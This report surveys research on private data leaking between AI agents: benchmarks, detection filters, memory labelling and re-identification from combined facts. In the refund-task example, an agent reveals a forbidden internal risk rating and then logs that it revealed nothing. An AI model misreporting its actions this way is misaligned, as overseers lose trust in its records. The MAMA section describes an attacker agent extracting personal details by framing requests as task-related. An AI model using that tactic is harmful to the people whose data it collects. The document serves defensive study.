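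Much of what *AgentLeak* calls leakage in memory is therefore exposure. The paper distinguishes sharing more than a task needs, which it measures, from data reaching an unauthorized party, which it does not claim to have shown in every case. It justifies its strict standard by citing privacy laws that require organizations to limit internal sharing too, and the risk that someone later compromises an agent or reads its logs. The paper also accepts that an organization might tolerate such sharing if it fully trusts its agents and secures its logs.

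The formula can also miss leaks because it checks only fields that someone put in the vault. If nobody had listed the employee's home airport as private, the travel agent could send it anywhere undetected.

A further problem is that one field is enough. The median scenario has about 26 fields that the agents should not pass on. If each had an independent chance of only 4.4 percent of appearing in a message, the share of runs with a leak would be

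1 − (1 − 0.044)²⁶ ≈ 0.69,

which is about the rate in the table. The chances are not really independent, since an agent that forwards a whole record reveals many fields at once. But the study recorded only whether each channel leaked, so its main results can't distinguish one stray detail from a complete medical file.

### Ordinary runs leaked as much as attacked ones

Half of *AgentLeak*'s scenarios include an attack, such as a malicious instruction in a document or a compromised tool. *Loose Lips* (2026), a study of conversations between agents with lasting memory, argues that the benchmark therefore measures whether someone can extract data, not whether cooperating agents give it away by accident.

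*AgentLeak*'s own results largely answer the criticism:

| Type of scenario | Leak in messages | Leak in memory |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 69.3% | 46.4% |
| Weak attack | 70.6% | 48.2% |
| Strong attack | 66.3% | 45.9% |

Attacks made almost no difference, so the agents seem to have shared the data simply because they were working together.

The benchmark's results are also inconsistent between tests. When the researchers tested four frameworks separately, without attacks, messages leaked in only 28 to 35 percent of runs. *AgentLeak* attributes the main test's higher rate of 68.8 percent to its attacks, but the rate in that test was 69.3 percent without attacks. Something else must explain the difference, perhaps the choice of scenarios or the way the agents were set up. In the smaller test of privacy instructions, final outputs leaked more often than messages and memory did, the reverse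 of the main finding.

The benchmark is good evidence that agents built on 2024 models often passed along private data they had no reason to share. Its exact rates are much less reliable, since the rate for messages in ordinary tasks could range from about 30 to 70 percent depending on the setup.

### More agents, same secrets

*AgentLeak* tested only pairs of agents. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) ran 485 of *AgentLeak*'s scenarios with larger teams, following one private field in each. It used the model Qwen3-32B with LangGraph and compared three arrangements: a coordinator with workers, a group of equals that can all contact one another, and a hierarchy with a leader, two middle managers and four workers.

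They measured how often the private field appeared anywhere it should not, which they call surface leakage, and how often it reached an agent that the larger arrangement had added. The table gives the second measure for runs without an attack:

| Arrangement | Field reached an added agent |
|---|---|
| Coordinator and one worker | 0% |
| Coordinator and six workers | 35.3% |
| Four equals | 45.6% |
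| Seven equals | 44.1% |
| Ten equals | 44.7% |
| Seven agents in a hierarchy | 49.9% |

Under the strongest attack, the figure for the hierarchy rose only to 52.2 percent. Surface leakage stayed between 60.6 and 62.8 percent in every arrangement, with or without attacks. A larger team therefore did not make a leak more likely, but it let leaked data spread to more places.

The rise from zero is partly a matter of definition, because a team of two has no added agents for data to reach. The researchers also kept the original access rules when they enlarged the teams, so no added agent was entitled to the private field. A real firm that added a billing agent would probably authorize it to see some billing data. The differences among the larger teams are more informative. They suggest that the number of agents matters little, since teams of ten equals did no worse than teams of four.

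The conversations were also partly scripted. In some turns, one agent asked another to confirm or restate a particular private value. In the longer conversations the researchers analyzed, these requests made up about 8 percent of turns but 58 percent of the turns that disclosed the private value. An agent disclosed it in 25.9 percent of these turns and in at most 2.7 percent of any other kind. No agent had to be malicious for a disclosure to happen, but the rates would be lower in work where agents seldom ask each other such direct questions.

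The model affected the results more than the arrangement did. Across the larger teams, the field reached an added agent in 57 to 66 percent of runs with GPT-5-mini, 21 to 24 percent with Llama 3.3 and 9 to 12 percent with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

### A 150-fold difference between frameworks

Ogundoyin and Ikram also ran the 485 scenarios in eight frameworks that coordinate agents in different ways, and used the same model, instructions and access rules in each. The percentages below appear to be shares of recorded events, such as messages and tool calls, so they can't be compared directly with the earlier rates for whole runs.

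| Framework | Leakage |
|---|---|
| AutoGen | 43.38% |
| LangChain | 25.50% |
| LangGraph | 23.71% |
| CrewAI | 21.01% |
| Semantic Kernel | 0.67% |
| LlamaIndex | 0.50% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 0.48% |
| Google ADK | 0.29% |

AutoGen's rate is about 150 times ADK's. The order of the bottom four means little, because they differ by less than the variation between repeated tests. But the gap between the two halves of the table remained when the researchers repeated the experiment at other settings.

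Some low scores may reflect mistakes, since an agent that passes on the wrong account number has not revealed the real one. When the researchers could check a value that an agent had passed on, it was correct 87 percent of the time in AutoGen but only 47 percent in ADK. But the gap in scores persisted when they counted only exact values, so errors do not account for it.

The storage default does not explain the gap either. LangGraph, CrewAI and ADK all leave a job's shared data open, yet ADK's agents leaked far less. Perhaps this is because ADK does not automatically pass shared values to the language model, so the data may have been accessible without being leaked. This is a guess, because the experiment did not isolate the cause.

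A closer comparison of LangGraph and AutoGen gives more direct evidence about shared storage. In the seven-agent hierarchy, Ogundoyin and Ikram identified the agent that first obtained the private field and counted the steps between it and the added agents:

| Nearest added agent | AutoGen | LangGraph |
|---|---|---|
| One step away | 34.0% | 55.9% |
| Two or more steps away | 2.8% | 60.3% |

In AutoGen, data could travel two steps only if the agent in the middle repeated it in a message, which it usually didn't. LangGraph's agents could read the data from the shared state, so distance offered no protection. The researchers caution that the frameworks also differ in scheduling and other respects, but the result is what one would expect if an open store removed a barrier that message passing happens to provide.

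How frameworks compare also depends on the measure. AutoGen had the highest leakage of the eight frameworks, but in the hierarchy its added agents received the private field about half as often as LangGraph's.

### An agent that asks for secrets

Distance also mattered in an earlier experiment with a hostile agent. *Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the Android study, describes a test called MAMA (Multi-Agent Memory Attack). One agent holds an invented document, such as an adoption certificate with a child's name, date of birth and identification number. All the agents work on a general question that doesn't require those details, such as what the identification number on an adoption certificate is for. An attacker among them tries to collect the details over ten rounds of conversation.

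The researchers first told the attacker openly to steal personal data, but the models often refused. They then told it to present its questions as necessary for the task, which worked better.

MAMA's leak rate is the share of private details that the attacker recovers, directly or by inference from what it has heard. With Llama 3.1 and six agents in a chain, it fell steadily with distance:

| Steps between attacker and document holder | Details recovered |
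|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% |
| 2 | 13.5% |
| 3 | 6.4% |
| 4 | 3.5% |
| 5 | 1.3% |

When all the agents could communicate with one another, the attacker recovered about 25 percent on average. Most of the leakage happened within the first three or four rounds.

Liu, Cao and colleagues recommend sparse networks that keep agents with private data away from those that might misuse it. The advice fits their results for Llama and DeepSeek, but the evidence is weaker for the two OpenAI models, which leaked less than 8 percent in every arrangement. With four agents on GPT-4o-mini, for instance, the fully connected network leaked slightly less than the tree-shaped one. The dataset is also small, with 104 private details across 25 tasks.

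MAMA puts the private document in one agent's instructions, and the attacker can learn about it only through messages. Despite its name, MAMA therefore does not test a shared memory store. In LangGraph's terms, the setup resembles a team whose agents have closed storage but can still send each other messages.

### Ordinary office work

The AI Safety Institutes of Singapore and Korea tested agents that had more access than they needed, with nobody attacking them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) covers 12 tasks, such as welcoming new employees, handling refunds and writing public help pages. Each agent worked alone, using email, databases, file folders and other tools. The researchers deliberately left irrelevant files and records within reach, so each agent had to decide what to open and what to pass on.

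Each institute built its own version of the tests and ran every task ten times with three unnamed models. A run was "fully safe" if the agent met every data-handling requirement that applied. Combining the results for all 12 tasks gives these shares:

| Model | Fully safe, Singapore | Fully safe, Korea | Also fully correct, Singapore | Also fully correct, Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49.1% | 48.7% | 19.0% | 17.5% |
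| B | 80.9% | 77.5% | 47.8% | 33.3% |
| C | 46.4% | 43.1% | 21.4% | 22.5% |

The institutes' safety results agree closely, which makes these figures more credible than those of a single laboratory. Agents that did a task well could still mishandle data. In one task, a pushy customer asked why a laptop was late and who supplied it. In all of Singapore's runs of this task, Models A and C handled the order correctly but broke at least one data-handling rule.

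An agent can also state a rule in its reasoning and then break it. In a refund task, the agent noted that it must not tell the customer about an internal "critical" risk rating. It then sent the customer a message that included the rating. Afterward it recorded that it had revealed nothing, so anyone relying on its account would have missed the leak.

These results show what agents tend to do with open access, and a second agent that reads a shared folder has to make the same choices. However, each agent worked alone and usually disclosed data to a person, so the results do not measure how often agents leak to one another.

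Deciding what to count was difficult here too. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes an earlier round with different models. In that round, the language model that scored the runs sometimes counted merely reading sensitive data as a violation, and human reviewers disagreed with 18 percent of its safety judgments. The later round used revised criteria, and disagreement fell to less than 5 percent.

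### Newer models still leak

Models newer than GPT-4o still leak information. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and framework on 936 tasks in October. Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code leaked least, in 32.5 percent of tasks, while Gemini 3.8 Flash with Google ADK leaked in 94.4 percent. When the researchers ran each task five times, the share of tasks with at least one leak was 4 to 19 percentage points higher than in a single run.

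In one example, a recruiter asks an agent built on GPT-6 Astra to update a hiring manager about a candidate. The agent finds a confidential background check among the recruiter's documents and includes it in the message, although the update did not require it.

The researchers deliberately made the test hard. They had a language model rewrite the instructions to make leaks more likely, for example by asking for a briefing that the recipient could understand without other documents. The leak rates are therefore probably higher than they would be for a typical mix of tasks, although the instructions never asked for private data directly and people do make requests like these at work. However, the researchers treated a detail as protected only if a model playing three people with different attitudes to privacy agreed each time that sharing it was wrong, which should exclude most debatable cases.

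ADK's high rate seems inconsistent with its 0.29 percent in Ogundoyin and Ikram's comparison, but the two studies used different models and measured different things. One counted events within a team, and the other counted tasks in which an agent told somebody too much. A framework's good result in one test is therefore a poor guide to its safety elsewhere.

Claude Opus 5's 32.5 percent does not mean that it leaks more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose figure in *AgentLeak* was 28.1 percent. The tasks were different, and no study has run the same test on both generations. The newer results do show that better models have not solved the problem.

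### Card numbers stay in, calendars get out

Agents were usually better at protecting data that looks sensitive. Guo and colleagues found that agents leaked credit card details in 17.1 percent of cases and Social Security numbers in 29.4 percent, but booking details in 76.5 percent and personal preferences in 84.7 percent. Agents leaked more from calendars than from any other source.

The other tests had similar results. In MAMA, agents leaked times and places most, and official identification numbers almost never. In Ogundoyin and Ikram's hierarchy, Gemini 3.7 Flash passed structured identifiers such as phone numbers and birth dates to added agents in less than 4 percent of cases, but internal notes in 36.4 percent. Baek and colleagues found that agents reliably recognized passwords and access keys but failed when the right choice depended on who would receive the information.

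The general pattern has exceptions. Gemini shared criminal histories in 63.6 percent of cases, and in *AgentLeak*, messages leaked most often in healthcare, at 87.1 percent. Still, the pattern suggests that under ticket 4471, the calendar note and the travel record would be most likely to spread, and a developer would probably overlook both.

### Messages and stored data

Most of this evidence concerns what agents say to each other, or to people, and not what they leave in storage:

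| Test | Messages between agents | Shared stored data |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentLeak* | Every run | Memory in every run, logs in a sample |
| Ogundoyin and Ikram | Every run, and the source of the main result | Memory, logs and saved files |
| MAMA | Every run | None |
| Baek and colleagues | None | None |
| Guo and colleagues | None | None |

In *AgentLeak*, memory accounts for about 40 percent of the leaks found inside the two-agent teams, if leaks in messages and leaks in memory are each counted at most once per run. Whenever private data appeared in memory, it also appeared in a message or in the final output, so closing only the memory would not have made any run clean by the benchmark's standard. Closing it could still have helped in practice, because a message goes to one agent at one moment, while a memory entry may be available to agents that join much later.

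The memory figure also describes what agents wrote, not what others read, whereas a needless detail in a message has at least reached somebody.

Logs may be a bigger problem than memory. In a sample of 100 scenarios, *AgentLeak* found private data in every model's logs more than 60 percent of the time. The figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 85 percent, because its reasoning included private details even when it decided not to pass them on.

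*PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark of 265 scenarios in which agents serve several users, comes closer to testing storage itself because it compares different memory arrangements. Memory helped agents judge what was appropriate for a task, but it also caused more information to leak between users. Agents were more likely to share information improperly when it looked relevant to the task than when it was clearly unrelated. According to *PrivacyFlow* (2026), another benchmark of agent privacy, the *PiSAs* scenarios are scripted and involve no tool calls, so the agents could not search one another's files.

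None of these studies reports how often agents open working files that other agents have left in a shared folder and pass on something private from them. That rate would be the most directly relevant to the choice of default.

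## Can anyone tell, when data is written, that it will later matter?

If a store is open except for sensitive files, someone or something has to decide how sensitive each piece of data is when an agent stores it, before anyone knows who will read it or why. The system's developer, a privacy expert, or a program that checks each file could make that decision.

A direct test would be to label many stored files as harmless or not, wait a year or two, and count how many of the "harmless" ones had caused trouble. The studies below all measured related skills instead, such as knowing what data an app handles or finding private details in a text.

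### Developers describing their own apps

Apple and Google ask app developers to declare which kinds of data their apps collect, and both app stores show users the developer's own answers. Apple introduced its privacy labels in December 2020, and Google added its Data safety section in 2022.

In *Matcha* (Li, Cranor and colleagues, 2024), 12 developers each labeled the data use of an app they had worked on, first with Google's form and then with a plugin called Matcha. The plugin searches an app's code for places where it reads user data or sends it elsewhere, and asks the developer about each one. With the form, the developers reported 52 types of data. With the plugin, they added 74 and removed 34, for a total of 92. Eleven of the 12 corrected at least one error, and 77 percent of the corrections were for things they had left out.

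Some developers had forgotten. One no longer remembered adding Google's advertising library to the app. Another knew about the library but assumed it couldn't locate users because the app had no location permission. The library instead estimated each user's location from their internet address. Code from other companies accounted for 78 percent of the corrected errors.

Others misunderstood the form, for example by declaring data that never left the phone, which Google does not count as collected. *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023) summarizes an interview study with 12 iPhone app developers that found much the same causes.

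The Android storage studies could not show whether developers had misjudged their files or never thought about them. Li and colleagues found some evidence that not thinking is a large part of the problem. Their participants mostly answered Google's form from memory, and did better when a plugin showed them a question beside the relevant line of code. Labeling an app took 30 minutes on average with the plugin and about 10 with the form. The study was small and had no independent record of what the apps did. The developers also used the plugin second, so practice may have helped them.

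Larger studies found many errors too. In *Lalaine*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2022) ran 5,102 iPhone apps and compared the data they sent with their privacy labels. The labels of 3,423 apps, or 67 percent, did not match, mostly because they omitted something. The researchers favored apps that used sensitive functions or whose labels conflicted with their privacy policies, so this isn't the rate for the whole app store.

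Even a careful developer could have mislabeled an app by following instructions. Xiao and colleagues checked the labeling advice from 18 companies that supply code to app developers, and found that 14 gave incorrect, incomplete or vague advice. Code from Flurry, an analytics service, collected precise locations in 76 apps, but Flurry did not advise developers to declare location data.

*Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun and Bello, 2026) compared the Data safety labels of 6,051 Android apps with the apps' privacy policies. The two differed on about a third of disclosures, and more than 90 percent of the apps had at least one mismatch. The second figure is less alarming than it sounds because each app had up to 28 chances of a mismatch, one for collecting and one for sharing each of 14 categories of data. Developers write both documents, so a mismatch does not show which one is wrong. Sometimes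 neither may be wrong, since a policy can describe transfers to service providers that the label leaves out.

Declaring data is also a different task from judging its sensitivity. On the forms, developers state whether an app collects a certain type of data, not whether someone could misuse it. A developer might know that location data is sensitive and still fail to declare it because another company's code collected it. Developers may also have a reason to declare too little, since a long label could put users off. The error rates therefore don't measure how often developers misjudge sensitivity.

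They do show that developers often don't know what data their software handles. Developers can't judge whether data will matter later if they don't know about it. The raw tool results that an agent stores create the same problem.

### Text that an agent has not written yet

App developers have an advantage over people who build agents because they usually define the fields an app stores, such as "phone number" or "date of birth", and can decide how to protect each one before anyone uses the app.

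Khedkar, Mondal and Bodden (2024), in *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?*, divide app data into four groups. Some data, such as a passport number, identifies a person directly. Some, such as an age, identifies a person only when combined with other information. A third group, which includes passwords, gives access to something. The last group, which includes the contents of emails and messages, may or may not identify someone, and a program can't determine which by examining the app's code. They conclude that such data needs protection, although nobody can say in advance exactly what it reveals.

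Most of what agents write belongs in the last group. The developer of the calendar agent can know that it will save notes about meetings, but not whether it will write "no meetings Tuesday mornings" or "no meetings Tuesday mornings because of dialysis" in a particular note, because the agent chooses the words while it works. A developer could mark everything from the insurer's database as medical before the agent runs, but that would miss a medical detail an employee mentions while arranging a meeting.

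A person could check each note as the agent writes it, but this would be slow. In Li and colleagues' study, each annotation took a developer an average of 1.3 minutes. At that speed, checking 200 notes would take more than four hours.

### Experts who know the task

Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which online workers and privacy experts sorted examples of data sharing into set categories. Even the experts understood the categories in very different ways.

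Experts agreed much more closely in *AgentLeak*. Two specialists in each domain, such as healthcare compliance officers or financial auditors, read a task description and rated each private data field from 1 ("definitely not required") to 4 ("definitely required"). *AgentLeak* allowed an agent to share a field only if both specialists rated it 3 or higher.

The benchmark measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

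κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of fields on which the experts agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The scores were 0.82 for healthcare, 0.81 for law, 0.79 for finance and 0.75 for corporate work.

The correction for chance matters because a typical task needed only three of the 29 private fields. Experts who each picked three fields at random would still agree on about 81 percent of the fields, mainly by rejecting the same ones. If each rating is a simple yes or no, a kappa of 0.8 corresponds to about 96 percent agreement, or roughly one disputed field per scenario. That is very good, although one disputed field is not trivial when only three are needed.

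The experts probably agreed because their question was easier. They knew the task, had a complete list of the data, and had to decide only what the task required. The comparison with the earlier experiment is loose, since the people, materials and questions all differed, but it fits Nissenbaum's emphasis on the recipient and the conditions.

High agreement does not prove the experts were right, because two people with the same training can overlook the same thing. They also judged one task at a time, and judging whether a scheduling agent needs a diagnosis today is different from predicting whether a note in its folder will matter to an agent the firm adds next year.

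### Software that looks for private data

A program can check every file, which no person could do. *AgentLeak* compared several ways of finding private data in 1,000 pieces of text from agents' work:

| Method | Private data found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Exact markers | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Markers and patterns, such as the format of a card number | 18.0% | 0.2% |
| Language model | 92.6% | 6.2% |
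| All three | 93.4% | 4.8% |

The markers were unique strings the researchers had planted in some of the data, so an ordinary company could not use this method on its existing files. Pattern matching can detect a card number but not a sentence such as "she is waiting for her test results". Most of the leaks in the benchmark were sentences like this, which is why the language model made such a difference.

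A more cautious setting makes the model find more private data but also raise more false alarms. At the chosen setting, it missed 7.4 percent of private items. A stricter standard of proof reduced false alarms to 1.2 percent in a calibration test, but the model then missed 21.3 percent of private items.

False alarms are a bigger problem when private data is rare. The benchmark's figures imply that about half of the test texts contained private data. Suppose instead that only 50 of an agent's 1,000 notes are private. At the rates for all three methods, the software would find about 47 of the 50, but it would also flag about 46 harmless notes, so almost half of its warnings would be wrong.

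The 93 percent also comes from an easier task than predicting what will matter, because the benchmark already defines which fields are private.

### A filter that considers the recipient

Ogundoyin and Ikram tried to block leaks while agents were working. Their filter, RECONS, inspects what an agent writes before anyone else receives it, in three steps:

1. Pattern rules, a program that recognizes names and similar items, and a language model look for private data.
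2. If the filter finds some, it checks whether the recipient is authorized to have it.
3. If not, the filter disguises or removes the data. It encrypts an account number into another number of the same format, replaces a name with a made-up one, and rewrites or deletes a sensitive passage.

The final test contained 34,884 appearances of private data across 405 scenarios. Without a filter, unauthorized recipients could read 96.7 percent of the data they should not have received. The filters changed this as follows:

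| Filter | Unauthorized data still readable | Authorized data kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio, an existing tool for finding and removing private data | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Removing everything the detector finds | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |
| RECONS with a fixed list of permitted fields | 29.81% | 100% |

RECONS blocked almost as much unauthorized data as the filter that removed everything, and it kept far more of the authorized data. However, the result for authorized data is based on only 303 appearances of such data in 10 scenarios. A simple list of permitted fields, which ignored who the recipient was, kept all of the authorized data and let through only slightly more unauthorized data than RECONS did. Ogundoyin and Ikram also report that 0 percent of authorized data was kept when there was no filter, which doesn't fit their definition because nothing had been removed.

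Of the unauthorized data that remained readable under RECONS, 95.5 percent had passed through because the detector missed it. Better rules about who may read what would not have helped with that data.

The detector had particular trouble with data that looks ordinary. The middle column below comes from an early development test, and the last from the final test:

| Type of data | Found in the early test | Still readable after RECONS |
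|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses and amounts | 85.0% | 17.6% |
| Identifiers with a set format, such as account numbers | 65.1% | 23.3% |
| Data that is sensitive in context, such as internal assessments | 36.0% | 55.7% |

Adjusting the detector helps when someone knows what it is missing. After the researchers added a rule for local phone numbers, it found 99.3 percent of them, up from 19.6 percent. Contextual data has no set format, so this kind of rule can't catch it. In a check of 60 examples, the language model found 39 of 40 private items and raised no false alarms, but in the final test more than half of the contextual data still got through.

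The early detector also did worse on storage. It found 85.3 percent of identifiers with a set format in messages between agents, but only 40.5 percent in what agents wrote to memory. Ogundoyin and Ikram note that memory entries hold values in separate fields, while messages put them in sentences. The surrounding words may have helped the detector, but the researchers did not test this.

RECONS can look up the recipient when one agent sends another a message or when an agent reads from memory. But when an agent writes to memory, there is no recipient yet, so RECONS has to fall back on a general list of permitted fields.

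### Labels that a model chooses

Some systems ask a language model to classify each record as an agent stores it. Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, describe a shared memory from Microsoft that works this way. It labels each memory "private" or "public", and the label then controls who can read it. A user *u* may read memory *m* if

label(*m*) = public, or label(*m*) = private and owner(*m*) = *u*.

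The system applies this rule to every search, so no prompt from a user can make it return someone else's private memory. But the rule relies on each memory's label, which is based on a language model's judgment.

The researchers tested the labels on invented conversations about coding, customer support, education and travel. Between 89.5 and 96.0 percent of the labels were correct, depending on the model. The test data contained 150 private memories and 56 public ones, so a program that called everything private would have been right about 73 percent of the time without exposing anything. Johnson and colleagues do not report how many errors marked a public memory private, which keeps useful information from other users, and how many marked a private memory public, which shows it to everyone.

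Some cases have no clear answer. In one example, a customer says a package seems delayed and asks whether the weather is the cause. The package is the customer's own business, but a storm that delays deliveries is public knowledge.

The calendar note under ticket 4471 is also hard to classify. The instructions to AIM's model treat individual schedules as private and team meetings as public, and "no meetings Tuesday mornings" concerns both. Even the right label would not keep the three agents' memories separate. AIM's private memories belong to a user, whichever agent wrote them, so the travel agent could read the medical status whenever it was working for that employee.

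If software labels every file, it also matters much less whether the store is open or closed by default. Suppose one firm keeps its store open and closes the files the software labels sensitive, while another keeps its store closed and opens the files the same software labels harmless. Both firms expose the same files, including private ones mislabeled as harmless. A closed default protects against those mistakes only if each file stays closed until someone has a reason to open it.

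Asking agents to be careful is less reliable than enforcing limits on what they can access. Ogundoyin and Ikram summarize results from PrivacyChecker, a 2025 method that prompts a model to consider who is sending information to whom, and about whom. In those results, models correctly identified sensitive content 98 percent of the time but still leaked it in about a third of interactions. The agent in the refund test did the same with the internal risk rating. A model that can recognize private data is useful for labeling files, but something other than the model has to enforce the labels.

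### Harmless until something changes

Even a correct classification of a file could be wrong by next year, because the file's readers, its uses or the law might change while the file stays the same.

New readers are the simplest case. During development, Ogundoyin and Ikram examined 2,092 instances of private data that an agent was about to pass to an unauthorized recipient. A fixed list of permitted fields let through only 50 of them (2.4 percent), but in all 50 the recipient was an agent that the researchers had added when they enlarged the team. The list had gone out of date without anyone changing it or the data.

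A new purpose can have the same effect. Suppose the firm with ticket 4471 later adds an agent that helps managers choose whom to promote. The calendar note was useful for arranging meetings, but the new agent might treat it as a sign that the employee is often unavailable. Nobody who saw the note on the day it was written could have been expected to foresee this.

App labels give some idea of how often such judgments change. *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (2023) followed apps from June 2022 to May 2023 and found that about 283,000 of them, or 40 percent, changed their Data safety label at least once. Some developers changed the label because they had added advertising or new features. One changed it because of new guidance on European privacy law, although the app itself had not changed. Others added features but forgot to update their labels. The form was new, so many of the changes probably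 corrected early mistakes, and the rate may have fallen since.

The longer a store keeps a file, the more opportunities there are for something to change. If a harmless file had a 1 percent chance each month of becoming sensitive, the chance that it would do so within three years would be

1 − 0.99³⁶ ≈ 0.30.

The 1 percent figure is an illustration, since nobody has measured the true rate. The rate would vary widely with the kind of data, because a cached weather forecast is much less likely to become sensitive than a note about a person.

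Data can also become less sensitive. An employee's travel dates reveal when their home will be empty, but this matters much less after they return. A label assigned before the trip would keep the file closed for no good reason. A file can also become revealing because of another file that did not exist when the first was labeled.

### Deciding when someone asks

The alternative is to keep the file closed and decide when another agent asks to read it. The two moments offer different information:

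| | When an agent writes the file | When another agent asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Why the data exists | Usually known | Known only if someone recorded it |
| Who wants it | Unknown | Known |
| What they want it for | Unknown | Known if the request is honest |
| Current laws and company rules | Known, but may change | Known |
| Decisions needed | One for every file | One for every request |

If the decision waits until someone asks for a file, people can judge whether a particular task needs it instead of predicting whether it will ever matter. They seem to make that judgment fairly well. *AgentLeak*'s experts could say whether a particular task needed a particular field, and someone considering the travel agent's request for the calendar note faces much the same question. If nobody ever asks for a file, as must be common with logs and half-finished drafts, nobody has to judge it.

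The measured benefit of knowing the recipient is still small. In the final RECONS test, checking the recipient reduced unauthorized disclosure by about half a percentage point compared with a fixed list, but it also blocked some data the recipient was allowed to have. A stronger reason to decide later is that the recipient is unknown when the data is written.

Deciding later also has problems. A popular file may need many decisions, and a misled agent can give a false reason for its request. The person or program deciding may also know less about the data than the agent that wrote it. If the calendar note reads only "no meetings Tuesday mornings", someone who sees it a year later can't tell whether the employee has a medical appointment or a gym class.

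An agent can reduce the last problem by recording facts when it writes a file, such as where the data came from, whom it concerns and why the agent needed it. These facts are much easier to get right than a judgment about sensitivity, and they stay true when the firm adds another agent. For example, the label "from the insurer, about one employee, for a treatment approval" would still be accurate after three years, even if the label "harmless" no longer was.

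Approving a request also requires some prediction, because the reader may pass the data on. Ogundoyin and Ikram tried a rule that blocked data whenever an authorized recipient had any route to an unauthorized agent, but it would have stopped 14 of the 17 disclosures that should have gone ahead. They left the rule out of RECONS and suggested tracking where data actually goes instead. If the travel agent receives the calendar note and copies it into its own file, someone will have to decide who may read that file too.

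## Can harmless pieces add up to something sensitive?

People usually judge each file alone, whether they do so when an agent writes it or when another agent asks for it. As the Android researchers warned, they can judge every file correctly and still expose a secret, because files that are harmless alone may reveal something sensitive together (a combination leak).

### Two bits that reveal nothing separately

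The simplest example uses two bits, *A* and *B*, which two people choose by tossing fair coins. The secret *S* is *A* xor *B*, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. One agent stores *A* and another stores *B*.

Someone who reads only *A* learns nothing about *S*, because *B* is equally likely to match *A* or not. Reading only *B* also reveals nothing, but reading both reveals *S*.

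Mutual information expresses this in numbers. If *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about *S* in bits, and *H*(*S* | *X*) is the uncertainty that remains after someone has seen *X*, then

*I*(*S*; *X*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *X*).

In this case, neither file alone gives any information about the secret (*I*(*S*; *A*) = 0 and *I*(*S*; *B*) = 0), but together they reveal all of it (*I*(*S*; *A*, *B*) = 1 bit). A reviewer who assessed each file separately would be correct to call each one harmless.

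Real data is rarely this tidy, and most files probably reveal a little alone and more together. If *A* were 1 nine times out of ten, for example, someone who read only *B* could guess the secret with 90 percent accuracy, and a careful reviewer might notice.

Reviewing combinations of files instead of single files quickly becomes impractical. A folder of 200 files contains 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. A reviewer would also have to consider future files and outside information, such as the distances the Android researchers used to help locate WeChat users.

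### Whose files are under ticket 4471?

The folder for ticket 4471 contains three facts that could help identify the employee. A fact that fits one person in *n* provides log₂ *n* bits of identifying information:

| Fact | Share of employees it fits | Number of employees | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home airport | 1 in 16 | 256 | 4 |
| No meetings on Tuesday mornings | 1 in 64 | 64 | 6 |
| Year they joined | 1 in 8 | 512 | 3 |

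Singling out one of 4,096 employees takes 12 bits, because 2¹² = 4,096. If the three facts are independent, they provide 4 + 6 + 3 = 13 bits, so the combination fits one person in 8,192. The expected number of other employees who match is

4,095 / 8,192 ≈ 0.5.

The chance that nobody else matches is about 61 percent. Someone who picked at random from the matching employees would choose the right one about 79 percent of the time, so they could probably link the medical status to the right person even though it has no name on it.

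The ticket number also helps make this possible, because it shows that the three files concern the same person. The reader still needs something to compare them with, such as a staff list and colleagues' calendars. The travel agent's record provides only 7 bits of information, which leaves about 32 other candidates. The calendar note, which looks like the least private file in the folder, reduces that number to about 0.5.

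The sum is only correct if the facts are independent. In general, the share of employees who match all three is

*P*(airport) × *P*(Tuesday | airport) × *P*(year | airport, Tuesday).

Suppose the firm opened an office near this airport and hired everyone there in the same year. Anyone who knows the airport then knows the year, so the year adds no information. The remaining 10 bits leave about four other candidates. If that office also holds a training session on Tuesday mornings, and the 64 people who attend are the only employees with that time blocked, the three facts fit all 64, and the medical status could belong to any of them.

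Correlation between attributes can also make a combination more revealing. Sweeney's *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000) gives a table of 12 patients, six of them white and five of them women. If race and sex were independent, you would expect two or three white women, but there is only one. Sweeney concluded that you generally cannot predict how rare a combination is from how common each part is. So the firm would have to check its staff list to know how many people match ticket 4471.

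### Birth dates and movie ratings

Sweeney's main concern was medical data that hospitals and states released without names. For twenty dollars, Sweeney bought the list of 54,805 registered voters in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with each voter's name, ZIP code (a US postal code), birth date and sex. Medical records often contained the ZIP code, birth date and sex too, so anyone with both datasets could use these facts to match a diagnosis to a name. Sweeney estimated from 1990 census data that the combination of all three was likely to be unique for 87 percent of Americans. Sweeney calls such a combination a quasi-identifier.

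Golle repeated the estimate with 2000 census data in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 63 percent. Either figure is high for three facts that many people would give to a stranger. But *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* estimates that the three facts provide 29.7 bits if they are independent, and about 28 are enough to give every American a different number. As with ticket 4471, a bit or two more than necessary makes identification likely but not certain.

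Even data that seems harmless, such as movie ratings, can identify people. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) studied ratings that Netflix had released for 500,000 subscribers without their names. They showed that someone who knew only a little about a subscriber, and had some of it wrong, could easily find that subscriber's record. By comparing the data with public ratings on the Internet Movie Database, they identified known users and uncovered their apparent political preferences.

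### Agents that do the matching

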